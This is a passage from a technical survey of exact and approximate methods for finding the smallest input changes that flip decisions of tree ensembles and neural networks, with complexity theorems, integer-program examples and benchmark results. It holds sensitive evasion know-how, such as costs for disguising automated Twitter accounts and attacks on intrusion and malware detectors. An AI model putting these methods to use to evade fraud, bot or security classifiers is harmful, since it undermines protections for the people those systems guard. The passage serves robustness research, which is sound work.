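Keeping the trees small is not enough, and neither is having only a few of them. Ordyniak and colleagues work out what happens when different quantities are small:

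| What is small | Search for the smallest flip |
|---|---|
| Each tree | NP-hard |
| Each tree and the change budget | W[1]-hard |
| The number of trees | Polynomial for any fixed number, but W[1]-hard |
| The number of trees and the change budget | W[1]-hard |
| The number of trees and each tree | Fixed-parameter tractable |

When the number of trees is fixed, the method of Ordyniak and colleagues merges them into one large tree. It attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf takes the majority decision of the original leaves along its path, and the single-tree search then runs on the merged tree. Three trees with eight leaves each produce at most 512 leaves, which is easy to search, but a hundred such trees could produce about 2 × 10^90.

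The last row of the table applies even if there is no limit on the number of changes. For example, ten trees with five tests each can use at most 50 features, so the search can ignore the rest, even if the form has thousands. But 50 yes/no features still have about 10^15 settings, so a fixed-parameter tractable search can still be slow in practice.

The trees can also be large if there are few of them and each has only a few leaves for one of the two decisions. For instance, each tree in a fraud model might have hundreds of leaves but only three that predict fraud. The theorem still guarantees a fixed exponent in the running time, but the other factor may be enormous.

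A small change budget k does not make neural networks easy to search either. Barceló and colleagues compare ReLU networks of different depths, using a series of complexity classes similar to W[1] but based on majority votes. If these classes are all different, as theorists assume, searching a 36-layer network is harder than searching a 6-layer one, even when k is small. Their proof assumes a limit on the number of digits in each weight.

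### Random noise in a network's weights

The hardness proofs use networks with carefully chosen weights, whereas training produces partly random weights. The hard cases might therefore disappear if every weight changed slightly. This happens with the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear optimisation problems. It can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but it is fast on average after small random changes to their numbers. The study of worst cases after random noise is called smoothed analysis.

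*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, preprint, July 2026) applies this approach to neural networks. An adversary chooses a ReLU network. Every weight and constant then receives independent noise from a normal distribution, and the results are clipped to between -2 and 2 and rounded. The verifier must always decide correctly whether the network's output stays at or below a threshold for every input in a given range.

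Soltanalian proves that no such verifier can run in polynomial expected time on every network the adversary might choose, unless randomised methods can solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which most theorists believe is impossible. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, when inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/2048.

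The proof again encodes 3-SAT, but ordinary 3-SAT would not be enough. The network's highest output is a third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. If a formula has 1,000 clauses and at most 999 can be satisfied together, the highest output is only a third of a point lower than if all of them could be. Noise in thousands of weights could easily hide this difference.

Soltanalian therefore uses a version in which either all the clauses can be true together, or every assignment makes at least a tenth of them false. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. With 1,000 clauses, the highest output is about 333 in the first case and at most 300 in the second. The threshold lies halfway between them, so the noise would have to move the output by almost 17 to change the answer. The proof shows that the average shift is at most about 9, and that the probability of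 a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of clauses. So a fast verifier for noisy networks would solve the original logical problem almost every time.

The theorem concerns networks that an adversary designs to be hard to verify, and Soltanalian does not claim that ordinary trained networks are usually hard. The theorem also lets any number of inputs vary within their ranges, and it does not cover tree ensembles. It therefore rules out one general reason to expect an easy search, but it does not show how long a search would take on a bank's model when only a few features can change.

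The verification problem becomes harder still if an adversary can choose the changes to the weights, for example by tampering with the memory that stores the model. Wurm's September preprint, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), studies networks whose weights can take any value within small ranges. When the weights are unknown as well as the inputs, the network multiplies unknown numbers by each other instead of multiplying unknown inputs by known weights.

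Wurm proves that deciding whether such a network can reach an unsafe output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP, and probably harder. The result holds even for networks without ReLU or any other nonlinear operation, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. Such tampering changes the model rather than the application form, so testing combinations of features on the original model would not reveal it.

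## Exact search with solvers

The fast methods in the last section don't help much with an ensemble of a hundred trees that share features. To search such a model exactly, researchers usually rewrite the search as a standard type of problem and run a solver, a general-purpose program for that type. The solver can take exponential time in the worst case, but it can often rule out huge groups of combinations without testing each one.

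Kantchelian and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, which is a problem of minimising a quantity subject to conditions on its variables. The quantity and the conditions are linear, meaning that they involve only multiplying variables by fixed numbers and adding the results. Some of the variables must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1.

### The loan model as an integer program

The loan model from the first section approves an application when the outputs of its three trees add up to more than 0. The applicant starts with all four features at 0 and a score of -2.

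In the program, the variables a, b, c and d describe the altered application, and each is 0 or 1. Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the altered application reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. If tree 1 tests a first, and then tests b when a is 1, it has three leaves:

| Leaf variable | When it is 1 | Value of the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | a = 0 | -2 |
| L2 | a = 1, b = 0 | -2 |
| L3 | a = 1, b = 1 | +3 |

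Trees 2 and 3 need only one leaf variable each, M for c = 1 and N for d = 1, because their other leaves are worth 0. The whole program is to minimise a + b + c + d, subject to these conditions:

1. L1 + L2 + L3 = 1
2. L2 + L3 = a
3. L3 ≤ b ≤ 1 - L2
4. M = c and N = d
5. -2·L1 - 2·L2 + 3·L3 + M + 0.5·N ≥ 0.5

The first condition means that the application reaches exactly one leaf of tree 1. The next two make that leaf agree with a and b. For instance, if a is 0, then L2 and L3 are both 0, and the third condition allows b to be 0 or 1 because the tree doesn't test b in that case.

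The last condition, the flip constraint, requires the score to be above 0. Solvers work with "at least" instead of "more than", but every score in this model is a multiple of 0.5, so the constraint can be written as a score of at least 0.5. The quantity to minimise is the L0 distance, since every feature that equals 1 has changed. If the applicant had started with a = 1, the first term would be 1 - a.

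This program is small enough to solve by hand. Because L1 + L2 equals 1 - L3, the flip constraint simplifies to

5·L3 + c + 0.5·d ≥ 2.5

The last two terms add up to at most 1.5, so L3 must be 1, which requires a and b to be 1. The optimal solution leaves c and d at 0 and has an objective value of 2.

A numeric feature needs one yes/no variable for each threshold in the trees. Suppose the trees compare income with 30,000 and 60,000. Let p be 1 if income is below 30,000, and q be 1 if it is below 60,000. The program needs the condition p ≤ q, because any income below 30,000 is also below 60,000. For an applicant who earns 45,000, the cost of changing her income is

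p + (1 - q)

This is 0 if her income stays between the two thresholds and 1 if it falls below 30,000 or rises to 60,000 or more, however large the change. With more thresholds, only the nearest one on each side of her income affects the cost.

The program grows in proportion to the model. An ensemble of 100 trees, each five tests deep, has at most 3,200 leaves, so the program needs at most that many leaf variables. A similar translation works for ReLU networks, with a yes/no variable for each unit that records whether it is active.

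### Branch and bound

Solvers usually handle integer programs by branch and bound. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, so a, b, c and d can take any value from 0 to 1, and it can solve this relaxed problem quickly. Every real flip also satisfies the relaxed conditions, so no real flip can have a lower objective value than the relaxed answer.

In the loan program, the cheapest relaxed solution has a and b both equal to 0.5, for a total cost of 1. Half a change to a yes/no feature is meaningless, but the result proves that a flip needs at least one change. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with a = 0 and the other with a = 1, and solves the relaxed problem in each. It continues in this way until no branches remain:

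| Values fixed so far | Lowest relaxed cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | split on a |
| a = 0 | no solution | discard |
| a = 1 | 1.5 | split on b |
| a = 1, b = 0 | no solution | discard |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | flip found |

Discarding the branch with a = 0 rules out eight of the 16 possible applications. The solver can also discard a branch that can't contain a solution with a lower cost than the best one found so far. If it had started with the solution that flips the decision by changing a and b, which has a cost of 2, it could have stopped at the third row. Any flip in that branch has a cost of at least 1.5, and costs are whole numbers, so none could have a cost below 2. A quick approximate search can therefore speed up an exact one by supplying a good solution at the start.

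The solver doesn't need to split on the leaf variables, because once a, b, c and d are whole numbers, the conditions force each leaf variable to be 0 or 1. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore let the leaf variables take fractional values, which leaves the solver fewer variables to split on. The number of branches can still double with every yes/no variable, and the solver can discard few of them early if the relaxed costs are far below the true ones.

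### Found, proved absent or timed out

When a solver looks for a flip within a budget of k changes, it may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A proof that none exists applies only to that instance, that model and the changes the program allowed. If the solver runs out of time, neither answer is proven, though the unfinished run can still provide useful information.

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues ran into this problem with a model that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s in 784-pixel images. They had hardened the model by adding training images with up to 28 pixels changed in each. The hardened model had 1,000 trees, each up to six tests deep. After a day on a six-core 3.2 GHz Xeon processor, the solver was still creating new branches. The researchers instead gave it a starting solution from their approximate method and reported the best flip it found within an hour.

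Such a flip gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. By this measure, the hardened model needed more pixel changes than any other model they tested. They had also used an approximate search on the previous leader, a support vector machine (another type of classifier), so the comparison is between two upper limits. Either model could have a smaller flip that the search missed.

Branch and bound also produces a lower limit on the number of changes needed, which is the smallest relaxed solution value among the branches still open. Suppose a run stops after finding a flip with six changes, when this limit is 3.2. Since the number of changes must be whole, every flip needs at least four. The unfinished search has therefore shown that an attacker who can change only three features can't succeed, but it hasn't settled whether four or five changes are enough.

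### Best-first search on a graph of changes

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a shortest-path problem on a graph. Each node is a possible instance, and each edge is an allowed change with a weight. The search looks for the path with the lowest total weight from the original instance to one with the opposite decision.

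Uniform-cost search finds this route by always continuing from the instance with the lowest cost so far, but it spends time on low-cost changes that don't lead to a flip. The A* algorithm adds an estimate of the remaining cost and continues from the instance with the lowest total. If the estimate is never higher than the true remaining cost, the first flip to reach the front of the queue has the lowest cost, because every other route would cost at least as much.

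The knapsack example from the last section shows how this works. The applicant needs a total gain above 5.5. Change A gains 5 and costs 4, while B and C each gain 3 and cost 3. No change gains more than 1.25 per unit of cost, so dividing the missing gain by 1.25 never overestimates the remaining cost:

| Changes made | Cost so far | Gain still missing | Estimated remaining cost | Estimated total |
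|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| B, C | 6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| A, B | 7 | none | 0 | 7 |
| A, C | 7 | none | 0 | 7 |

The search continues from A first and finds that A with B flips the decision at a cost of 7. It keeps going because B and C each have an estimated total cost of only 5. From them it reaches the flip that costs 6, the same answer that dynamic programming gave.

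Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression that detects automated Twitter accounts with 88% accuracy. They divided each numeric feature into 20 ranges, and one step moved one feature to a neighbouring range. On average, 2.2 steps were enough to disguise an automated account. The number of steps is not an L0 distance, because moving one feature by two ranges counts as two steps.

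A* examined up to 32 times fewer instances than uniform-cost search, although computing its estimates of the remaining cost sometimes cancelled out the time saved. Multiplying the estimates by 5 cut the running time by a factor of about 1,000. A* then guarantees only a cost of at most five times the minimum, but every flip it found in this test had the minimum cost.

The researchers also measured cost in market prices instead of steps, such as $2 for a ghost-written tweet and 2.5 cents for a like, and allowed only changes an attacker could buy. Under these rules, 70% of the automated accounts had a flip, at an average minimum cost of about $36, and the rest had none.

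For a linear model, estimating the remaining cost takes one simple calculation. Dynamic programming could also have solved the version with equal steps. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how A* would perform on a large tree ensemble, where even a safe estimate can take a lot of computation.

### Combining compatible leaves

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that starts from the leaves of an ensemble. Each leaf covers a range of values for every feature. Two leaves in different trees are compatible if some instance can reach both. If every pair in a set of leaves is compatible, one instance can reach them all. For example, if every pair of three income ranges overlaps, some income lies in all three.

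Each possible path through the whole ensemble is therefore a clique of leaves, one from each tree, with every pair compatible, like the groups of people who all know each other in the last section. A flip exists if the allowed changes can reach a clique whose total has the opposite sign.

To avoid listing every clique, the method begins with a rough limit on the score. Take an ensemble of three trees:

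- Tree 1 gives +2 if income is at least 60,000, and -1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +2 if income is below 30,000, and -1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives -2 if the applicant has a guarantor, and -3 otherwise.

The best leaves of the three trees add up to 2, which would mean approval, but no applicant can reach all three because no income is both above 60,000 and below 30,000. Compatible pairs of leaves from the first two trees add up to at most 1, and adding the best leaf of tree 3 brings the total to at most -1. This proves that the model rejects everyone, without checking whether the leaf from tree 3 is compatible with the other two.

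For larger ensembles, the method merges trees in small groups and adds up the best total from each group. If the result is too rough, it merges the groups with each other. Merging all the trees gives the exact answer but can take exponential time. Stopping earlier gives a smaller distance within which no flip exists.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a digit-recognition model with 200 boosted trees that had been through robust training. They used Intel Xeon Platinum 8160 processors and measured L∞ distance, the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1:

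| Method | Average time per image | Average distance | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 615 seconds | 0.264 | exact |
| Merging leaves | 12.6 seconds | 0.253 | lower limit |
| Integer program without whole numbers | 515 seconds | 0.019 | lower limit |

Merging leaves was about 49 times faster, but its task was easier because it only had to find a safe distance. The low value in the last row shows how weak the relaxed answer can be before the solver starts splitting. Across the standard models in the study, merging was about 3 to 3,000 times faster than the integer program, and its safe distance was 66% to 100% of the exact one.

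These times are for changes of limited size to any number of pixels. A limit on the number of changed features instead allows any value for a few features and no change to the others. The same method can handle this limit if it runs once for each set of features that could change. With 30 features and a limit of two changes, this takes 435 runs. Chen and colleagues do this for single pixels. Letting larger groups of features vary can reduce the number of runs, as a later section explains.

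### Searching many instances of the same model

A company that tests its model usually has thousands of instances to check. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that flips in the same model tend to use the same few features. In two datasets they examined closely, fewer than 10% of the features appeared in more than 5% of the flips.

One method first solves a few hundred instances and counts how often each feature changes. For later instances, it lets only the most frequently changed features vary. The other features keep their original values, so the method can remove every branch that would require them to change. For example, if age is fixed at 55, the test "age below 40" is always false.

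Any flip in the reduced ensemble is also a flip in the full one. But if the reduced search finds nothing, there may still be a flip that changes one of the fixed features. This happened in 6.4% of cases on average, even though the method let only 19% of the features vary. A safer version runs the full search whenever the reduced one fails or takes too long.

Cascioli and colleagues tested both versions with the integer program on ten datasets, again with a limit on L∞ distance. They used an Intel E3-1225 processor and allowed one second for a reduced search and one minute for a full one. The reduced search was 2.4 to 25.4 times faster than the full search. The safer version was up to about seven times faster, but it saved almost no time on some random forests, which more often needed the full search as well.

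The safer version finds a flip within the limit whenever the full search would, but not necessarily the smallest one, because the reduced search may return a larger flip that uses only the common features. It is therefore a faster way to answer the first question from the opening section, whether any flip exists within the limit, but not the second.

### More recent solver times

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), using exact search to check models for changes up to a set size took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees, and the time grew exponentially with model size.

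Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) compared the integer program with constraint programming in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*. Constraint programming represents income with a single variable, the number of an interval, instead of a yes/no variable for each threshold. Each choice removes other options. For example, if the altered application reaches a leaf that requires an income of at least 60,000, the solver removes all lower incomes, and then every leaf in the other trees that requires an income below 60,000.

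The main tests used ensembles of 100 trees, each up to five tests deep, on ten tabular datasets. Each search ran on eight threads of an AMD EPYC 9654 processor, with a limit of 900 seconds. These are the median times for five of the datasets, using random forests that add up class scores and the L1 distance:

| Dataset | Features | Constraint programming | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 9 | 3.4 seconds | 13.9 seconds |
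| Credit Card | 14 | 3.1 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Phishing | 30 | 2.1 seconds | 6.8 seconds |
| Online News | 47 | 6.3 seconds | 41.9 seconds |
| Spambase | 57 | 11.6 seconds | 61.9 seconds |

Constraint programming was also faster on every dataset when the researchers minimised the number of changed features. Much of its advantage came from setting up the problem faster, and the two methods took similar amounts of time once the solver had started. Both finished more than 99% of the searches.

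A third approach was usually fastest for forests in which every tree has an equal vote. It expresses the search as logical conditions, with a penalty for each change, and gives them to a solver for logic problems. A majority vote is easy to express this way, but adding up numerical scores takes many more conditions, which makes the method much slower.

All these solvers work with limited precision. Khouna and colleagues require the new class to win by a margin of about one ten-millionth, so a proof that no flip exists does not rule out a flip with a smaller margin.

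For an ordinary credit model with 100 shallow trees, finding the smallest change for one applicant can take a few seconds. At three seconds each, checking 10,000 applicants would take about eight hours on one machine. The results do not show that exact search can now handle a model like the hardened one from 2016. That model had ten times as many trees and 784 features, and the 2026 experiments did not include models hardened against attack.

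## Approximate search: greedy, random and evolutionary methods

An exact solver can run for a day without finding an answer, as one did on the hardened digit model. An approximate search tests only a small share of the combinations, so it can find a flip quickly, but a flip may still exist when it finds none.

### Greedy search

Greedy search makes the single change that raises the score most, then repeats this from the modified input until the decision flips or the budget runs out. In the model with 30 features and nine alternative values each, five greedy steps take at most 1,260 evaluations, while testing every combination of up to five changes takes 8.6 billion.

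For the rejected applicant in the loan model from the first section, greedy search goes as follows:

| Step | Gain from a | Gain from b | Gain from c | Gain from d | Choice | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | c | -1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | already changed | 0.5 | d | -0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | already changed | already changed | none | -0.5 |

The search stops without a flip, although changing a and b together would have produced one.

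Kantchelian and colleagues use a version that always makes the best available change, even when no change improves the score. It sets a or b at step 3 and the other at step 4, so it flips the decision with four changes where two are enough. It can also get stuck in a loop. If three features help only when all three change, and changing one alone slightly lowers the score, the search may keep changing one of them and undoing it.

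A clean-up step can shorten the result. Undoing c and d still leaves a score of 3, so the search can keep only a and b. But this doesn't always work. Suppose c, d and a fifth feature, e, each add 0.8. Greedy search changes all three and reaches a score of 0.4. Undoing any one of them brings back the rejection, so the search ends with three changes and never tries a and b together.

### Scoring every single change at once

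Even one greedy step can be slow on a large ensemble. An ensemble of 1,000 trees, each six tests deep, has up to 63,000 thresholds, and each threshold adds another value to try. Trying one value takes six tests in each of the 1,000 trees, so trying them all takes up to 378 million tests.

Kantchelian and colleagues found a quick way to identify the best single-feature change that goes through each tree only once. It follows every branch that the instance could take if at most one feature changed. At each leaf, it records which feature has to change, which values that feature can take and how much the tree's output changes. It then adds up the output changes across the trees for each feature and value to find the best change.

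In tree 1 of the loan model, the shortcut reaches the leaf for a = 1 and b = 0, where the gain is 0. It never reaches the leaf with a gain of +3, because that requires changing two features. So the shortcut makes greedy search faster but no better at finding pairs of changes.

If |f| is the size of the ensemble and |T| the number of trees, trying every value separately takes time proportional to |f| × |T| × log(|f| / |T|), while the shortcut takes time proportional to |f| × log |f|. In the example, the shortcut takes about a million steps instead of 378 million. Kantchelian and colleagues call this an exponential improvement, but both running times are polynomial, and the saving is roughly proportional to the number of trees.

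The saving was still large enough for them to generate more than 11 million altered images while training the hardened digit model. This training made the model's predictions harder to flip by changing a few pixels, but easier to flip with changes that are small in L1 or L∞ distance.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search works well when changes have diminishing returns. Let g(S) be the highest score that is possible when only the features in the set S may change. The function g is submodular if adding a feature x to a set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside it:

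g(S ∪ {x}) - g(S) ≥ g(T ∪ {x}) - g(T), whenever S is part of T

If g is submodular, k greedy steps achieve at least 1 - 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with k changes. To see why, suppose the best k changes gain G in total. Because returns diminish, at least one of them gains G/k or more on its own, so the first greedy step gains at least that much. By the same argument, each later step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to G. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 - 1/k)^k of G, which is 25% for two changes and never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

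The guarantee applies to the score, so it does not ensure a flip. If an applicant has a score of -2 and the best combination gains 2.5, 63% of that gain is about 1.6, which is less than the 2 needed for approval.

The pair a and b violates submodularity, because changing b gains 5 if a has changed and nothing otherwise. With two changes allowed, greedy search gains 1.5 out of a possible 5, or 30%, while submodularity would have guaranteed at least 75%.

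Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, state conditions under which two kinds of text classifier are submodular. Here the features are words, and each change replaces a word with a similar one:

- A recurrent network reads the words in order and carries a summary forward. It is submodular if the summary is a single number, the weights on the summary and on the output are positive, and the activation function is non-decreasing and concave, meaning that each extra unit of input adds no more than the last.
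- A convolutional network applies filters to short windows of text and keeps each filter's highest response. The theorem leaves out two of its usual layers, dropout and softmax. It requires that the windows don't overlap, that no output weight is negative and that no replacement lowers a filter's response.

A concave activation rules out the behaviour of a and b. ReLU is not concave, because it is flat below 0 and rises above it. The theorem for convolutional networks still allows ReLU, so its conditions appear too weak. For example, a filter that covers two words and computes ReLU(a + b - 1) meets all of them, but it outputs 0 after either change alone and 1 after both.

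The theorem also doesn't cover the recurrent network in the experiments, an LSTM with 512 hidden units. It applies to a simpler type of recurrent network with one hidden unit.

Lei and colleagues also tested a greedy search that changes several words per step. At each step, it picks the five words with the largest gradients, which measure how quickly the score responds to a small change in each feature. It then tries combinations of replacements for those words and keeps the best. On a convolutional network that detects fake news, with up to 20% of the words changed, this search succeeded on 45% of texts. A greedy search that changed one word at a time succeeded on 28% and took almost five times as long. Part of the difference came from noise, since the network randomly switched off 5% of its units during the test, which could hide the effect of changing a single word.

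Testing five features together can reveal a pair such as a and b only if both are among the five. In the ReLU version of the loan model, the unit for a and b receives -1 and outputs 0, and a small change in either feature leaves the output at 0. Both features therefore have a gradient of 0 and come last in the ranking.

### A weaker condition

Few real classifiers are submodular. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, use a weaker condition based on the submodularity ratio, γ. For a group of changes, this compares the gains from making each change alone with the gain from making them together:

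γ = (sum of the separate gains) / (joint gain)

A model's overall ratio, γ, is the lowest ratio over all groups and starting points up to a certain size. Greedy search achieves at least 1 - e^(-γ) of the best possible gain, which is the usual 63% when γ is 1. If two changes each gain 1 alone and 4 together, the ratio is 0.5 and the guarantee falls to 39%. Changes a and b each gain 0 alone and 5 together, so the ratio is 0 and there is no guarantee.

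Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the ratio for differentiable classifiers whose curvature stays within fixed bounds. The limit gets worse as the curvature increases. It does not cover tree ensembles, whose scores jump at each threshold.

To test the theory, they trained LSTMs on two datasets, one of computer intrusions, each recorded as a sequence of 20 actions, and one of patients' health records. For each dataset, they also trained a version with only positive weights, which makes the attacker's objective submodular. A gradient-guided greedy search needed an average of 1.71 changes to flip the ordinary intrusion model and 1.01 to flip the submodular one. For health records, the averages were 1.92 and 1.44. Submodularity, which gives greedy search its guarantee, thus also made the models easier to attack. Restricting the weights reduced accuracy on the intrusion data from 96% to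 89% but had little effect on the health data.

### Beam search

Greedy search fails on the loan model because it drops a and b after the first step. Beam search keeps several partial combinations instead of one. Its inputs are the model, the instance, the change budget and a beam width w. In each step, it tries adding each possible single change to each combination it has kept, then keeps the w best results. It stops when it finds a flip or reaches the budget.

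Beam search with a width of two keeps c and d after the first step, so it still misses the pair. If the width is three, it also keeps either a or b, which are tied for third place, and finds the flip in the next step.

In a model with 30 features, a and b might rank behind 28 features with small individual gains, and the beam would have to be 29 wide to include either. With one alternative value per feature, a beam that wide tests nearly every pair. A narrower beam needs far fewer evaluations. With nine alternative values per feature and a beam width of 10, two steps take 2,880 evaluations, compared with 35,505 for every single change and every pair.

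Best-first search, described in the last section, is a closely related method. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, tested a version called BF* on neural networks for tabular data, with a limit of 100 iterations. It reduced the accuracy of five credit-scoring networks from 66–70% to 39–61%, and that of five phishing-link detectors by at most 2.5 percentage points.

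### Random search

The simplest random search draws random combinations of k changes and tests them until it finds a flip or reaches a fixed number of tests. It doesn't rely on single changes having an effect, so it is as likely to try a and b as any other pair. How well it works depends on how common harmful combinations are. If only one of the 35,235 pairs in the 30-feature model flips the decision, it takes about 24,000 random draws to have an even chance of finding it. If 1% of the pairs flip the decision, about 300 draws give a 95% chance of finding one.

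Random search gives some evidence even when it finds nothing. If 300 random pairs produce no flip, probably no more than 1% of all pairs are harmful, though a single harmful pair may remain.

Stochastic greedy search combines greedy and random search. At each step, it draws a few possible changes at random and makes the best one. Wang and colleagues gave it ten candidates per step and stopped it after 60 seconds. It flipped 89% of the intrusion records but only 25% of the health records. A health record has 826,000 entries that could be changed (200 visits times 4,130 diagnosis codes), so ten random candidates will usually miss the ones that matter.

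A full greedy search, run for up to an hour per record, flipped every record in both datasets on the ordinary LSTMs, with one change on average. The experiment therefore shows how quickly each method finds a single harmful change, but it provides almost no evidence about pairs of changes that only work together.

### Choosing features like slot machines

A search can also use the results of its own tests to choose which features to concentrate on. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-Dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2023) treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide her plays between slot machines that have paid well and ones she has hardly tried. In the paper's method, FEAT, each feature is a machine, and the reward is how far changing that feature moves the model towards a wrong class.

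FEAT takes the instance, the model's scores and gradients, a change budget and a time limit. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Rank all features by gradient and keep the top L.
2. Change each of these features once and record its payout.
3. For a set number of rounds, change the feature with the highest bandit score and update its record.

The bandit score is the feature's average payout plus a bonus for uncertainty. If n is the number of times the search has tried the feature, t the total number of trials and v the variance of the payouts, the score is

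average + √(α × v × log t / n) + log t / n

where α controls how much to explore. For example, suppose that the payouts don't vary and there have been 11 trials. A feature with an average of 1.2 over ten trials scores about 1.4, and one with a payout of 1.1 from a single trial scores about 3.5, so the search tries the second feature again. After the set number of rounds, FEAT computes new gradients and starts over. It stops when it reaches the change budget or the time limit.

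Bao and colleagues compared FEAT with greedy search and with a version that picks its candidate features at random instead of by gradient. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of model evaluations for a successful attack:

| Dataset | Change budget | Greedy search | FEAT with random candidates | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 6 | 97%, 24,000 | 90%, 2,057 | 97%, 887 |
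| Intrusion records | 5 | 80%, 37,000 | 74%, 2,500 | 92%, 111 |
| Malware reports | 14 | 88%, 213,256 | 87%, 9,959 | 91%, 5,923 |
| Health records | 6 | 84%, 58,000 | 94%, 7,108 | 94%, 20 |

The bandit method with random candidates used 8 to 21 times fewer evaluations than greedy search, and using gradients reduced the number further. FEAT's average running times ranged from 0.14 to 2.9 seconds.

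However, this comparison used a version of greedy search that tested every new change together with every subset of the earlier ones, which doubled the work at each step. On the malware data, which has 5,000 yes/no features, plain greedy search would need at most about 70,000 evaluations for 14 changes. The version tested also had only 1,000 seconds per instance, which may be why it did worse on the intrusion and health records than in the 2020 tests.

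FEAT has a proven limit on how often it picks a feature other than the one with the best average payout. The limit concerns features one at a time, so it doesn't help with a and b. The proof also assumes that payouts stay the same, but changing one feature can alter the payouts of the others. Bao and colleagues restart the bandit regularly to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that they haven't proved this is enough. FEAT also needs gradients, so it doesn't apply directly to tree ensembles.

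### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of altered instances and combines them to make new ones. MOEVA, which Simonetto and colleagues regard as the best search-based attack on tabular models, works with tree ensembles and neural networks. Its inputs are an instance, the model's scores, a maximum distance and the rules for valid inputs. It searches for changes that simultaneously lower the score of the correct class, stay small and follow the rules.

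In each generation, MOEVA creates 100 new instances by mixing values from existing ones and making random changes. It then keeps the best 200 instances for the next generation. Simonetto and colleagues stopped it after 100 generations, or about 10,000 model evaluations for each original instance.

Mixing can produce pairs of changes that greedy search would miss. If one altered loan application has a and c set to 1 and another has b and d, a new application can take a from the first and b from the second. But neither a nor b raises the score without the other, and each makes the change larger, so the selection step tends to remove applications that have only one of them. Finding the pair therefore depends partly on luck.

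Running an evolutionary search for more generations can make it more effective. On a dataset of computer network traffic, two of the five networks still classified 94% and 41% of the attacked cases correctly after 100 generations, but none after 1,000. Those two networks had appeared robust only because the search stopped too early. Two other networks kept almost all their accuracy after 1,000 generations.

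On one credit-scoring network, by contrast, a longer search did worse. The population holds only 200 instances, and the search sometimes discarded a successful attack to make room for instances that did better on another goal. A population ten times larger solved this but took 3.4 times as long. Saving each successful attack as soon as the search finds it would also prevent these losses.

### Gradient first, then evolution

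Simonetto and colleagues also combined MOEVA with a faster gradient attack. The combination, called CAA, runs the gradient attack first, then runs MOEVA only on the instances where the gradient attack fails.

The gradient attack, CAPGD, moves all changeable features at once in the direction that most increases the model's error while following the rules for valid inputs. After each move, it brings the instance back within the maximum distance. When progress stalls, it halves the step size. It runs for ten iterations from the original instance and ten more from a random point nearby.

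The next table shows accuracy before and after each attack on some of the networks, along with the running time. TabTransformer, RLN, VIME and TabNet are neural network designs for tabular data:

| Task and network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1%, 5 s | 10.7%, 124 s | 7.9%, 83 s |
| Credit scoring, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2%, 1 s | 0.8%, 50 s | 0.0%, 10 s |
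| Network traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1%, 4 s | 40.8%, 107 s | 40.8%, 116 s |
| Network traffic, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3%, 4 s | 95.3%, 98 s | 95.3%, 110 s |
| Intensive-care survival, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2%, 5 s | 13.9%, 77 s | 5.3%, 25 s |

CAA matched or beat the other attacks in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network. BF* did slightly better on the remaining one, a credit-scoring network. Each half of CAA flipped hundreds of instances that the other missed. On the network traffic data, CAPGD achieved nothing, so running it first only added time.

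These figures don't measure how many features an attacker has to change. The limit was an L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 0.5. An attack can stay within this limit while changing dozens of features slightly, but it may be unable to change a single yes/no feature, because going from 0 to 1 is a distance of 1 unless the data uses a smaller scale. Changing both a and b would be a distance of about 1.4, so a model that withstands CAA at this limit could still have a harmful pair.

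### When the attacker sees only the decision

Every method so far except simple random search uses the model's score, but an applicant usually learns only whether the answer is yes or no. In the loan example, each change on its own gives the same answer, "reject", so greedy search cannot rank the changes.

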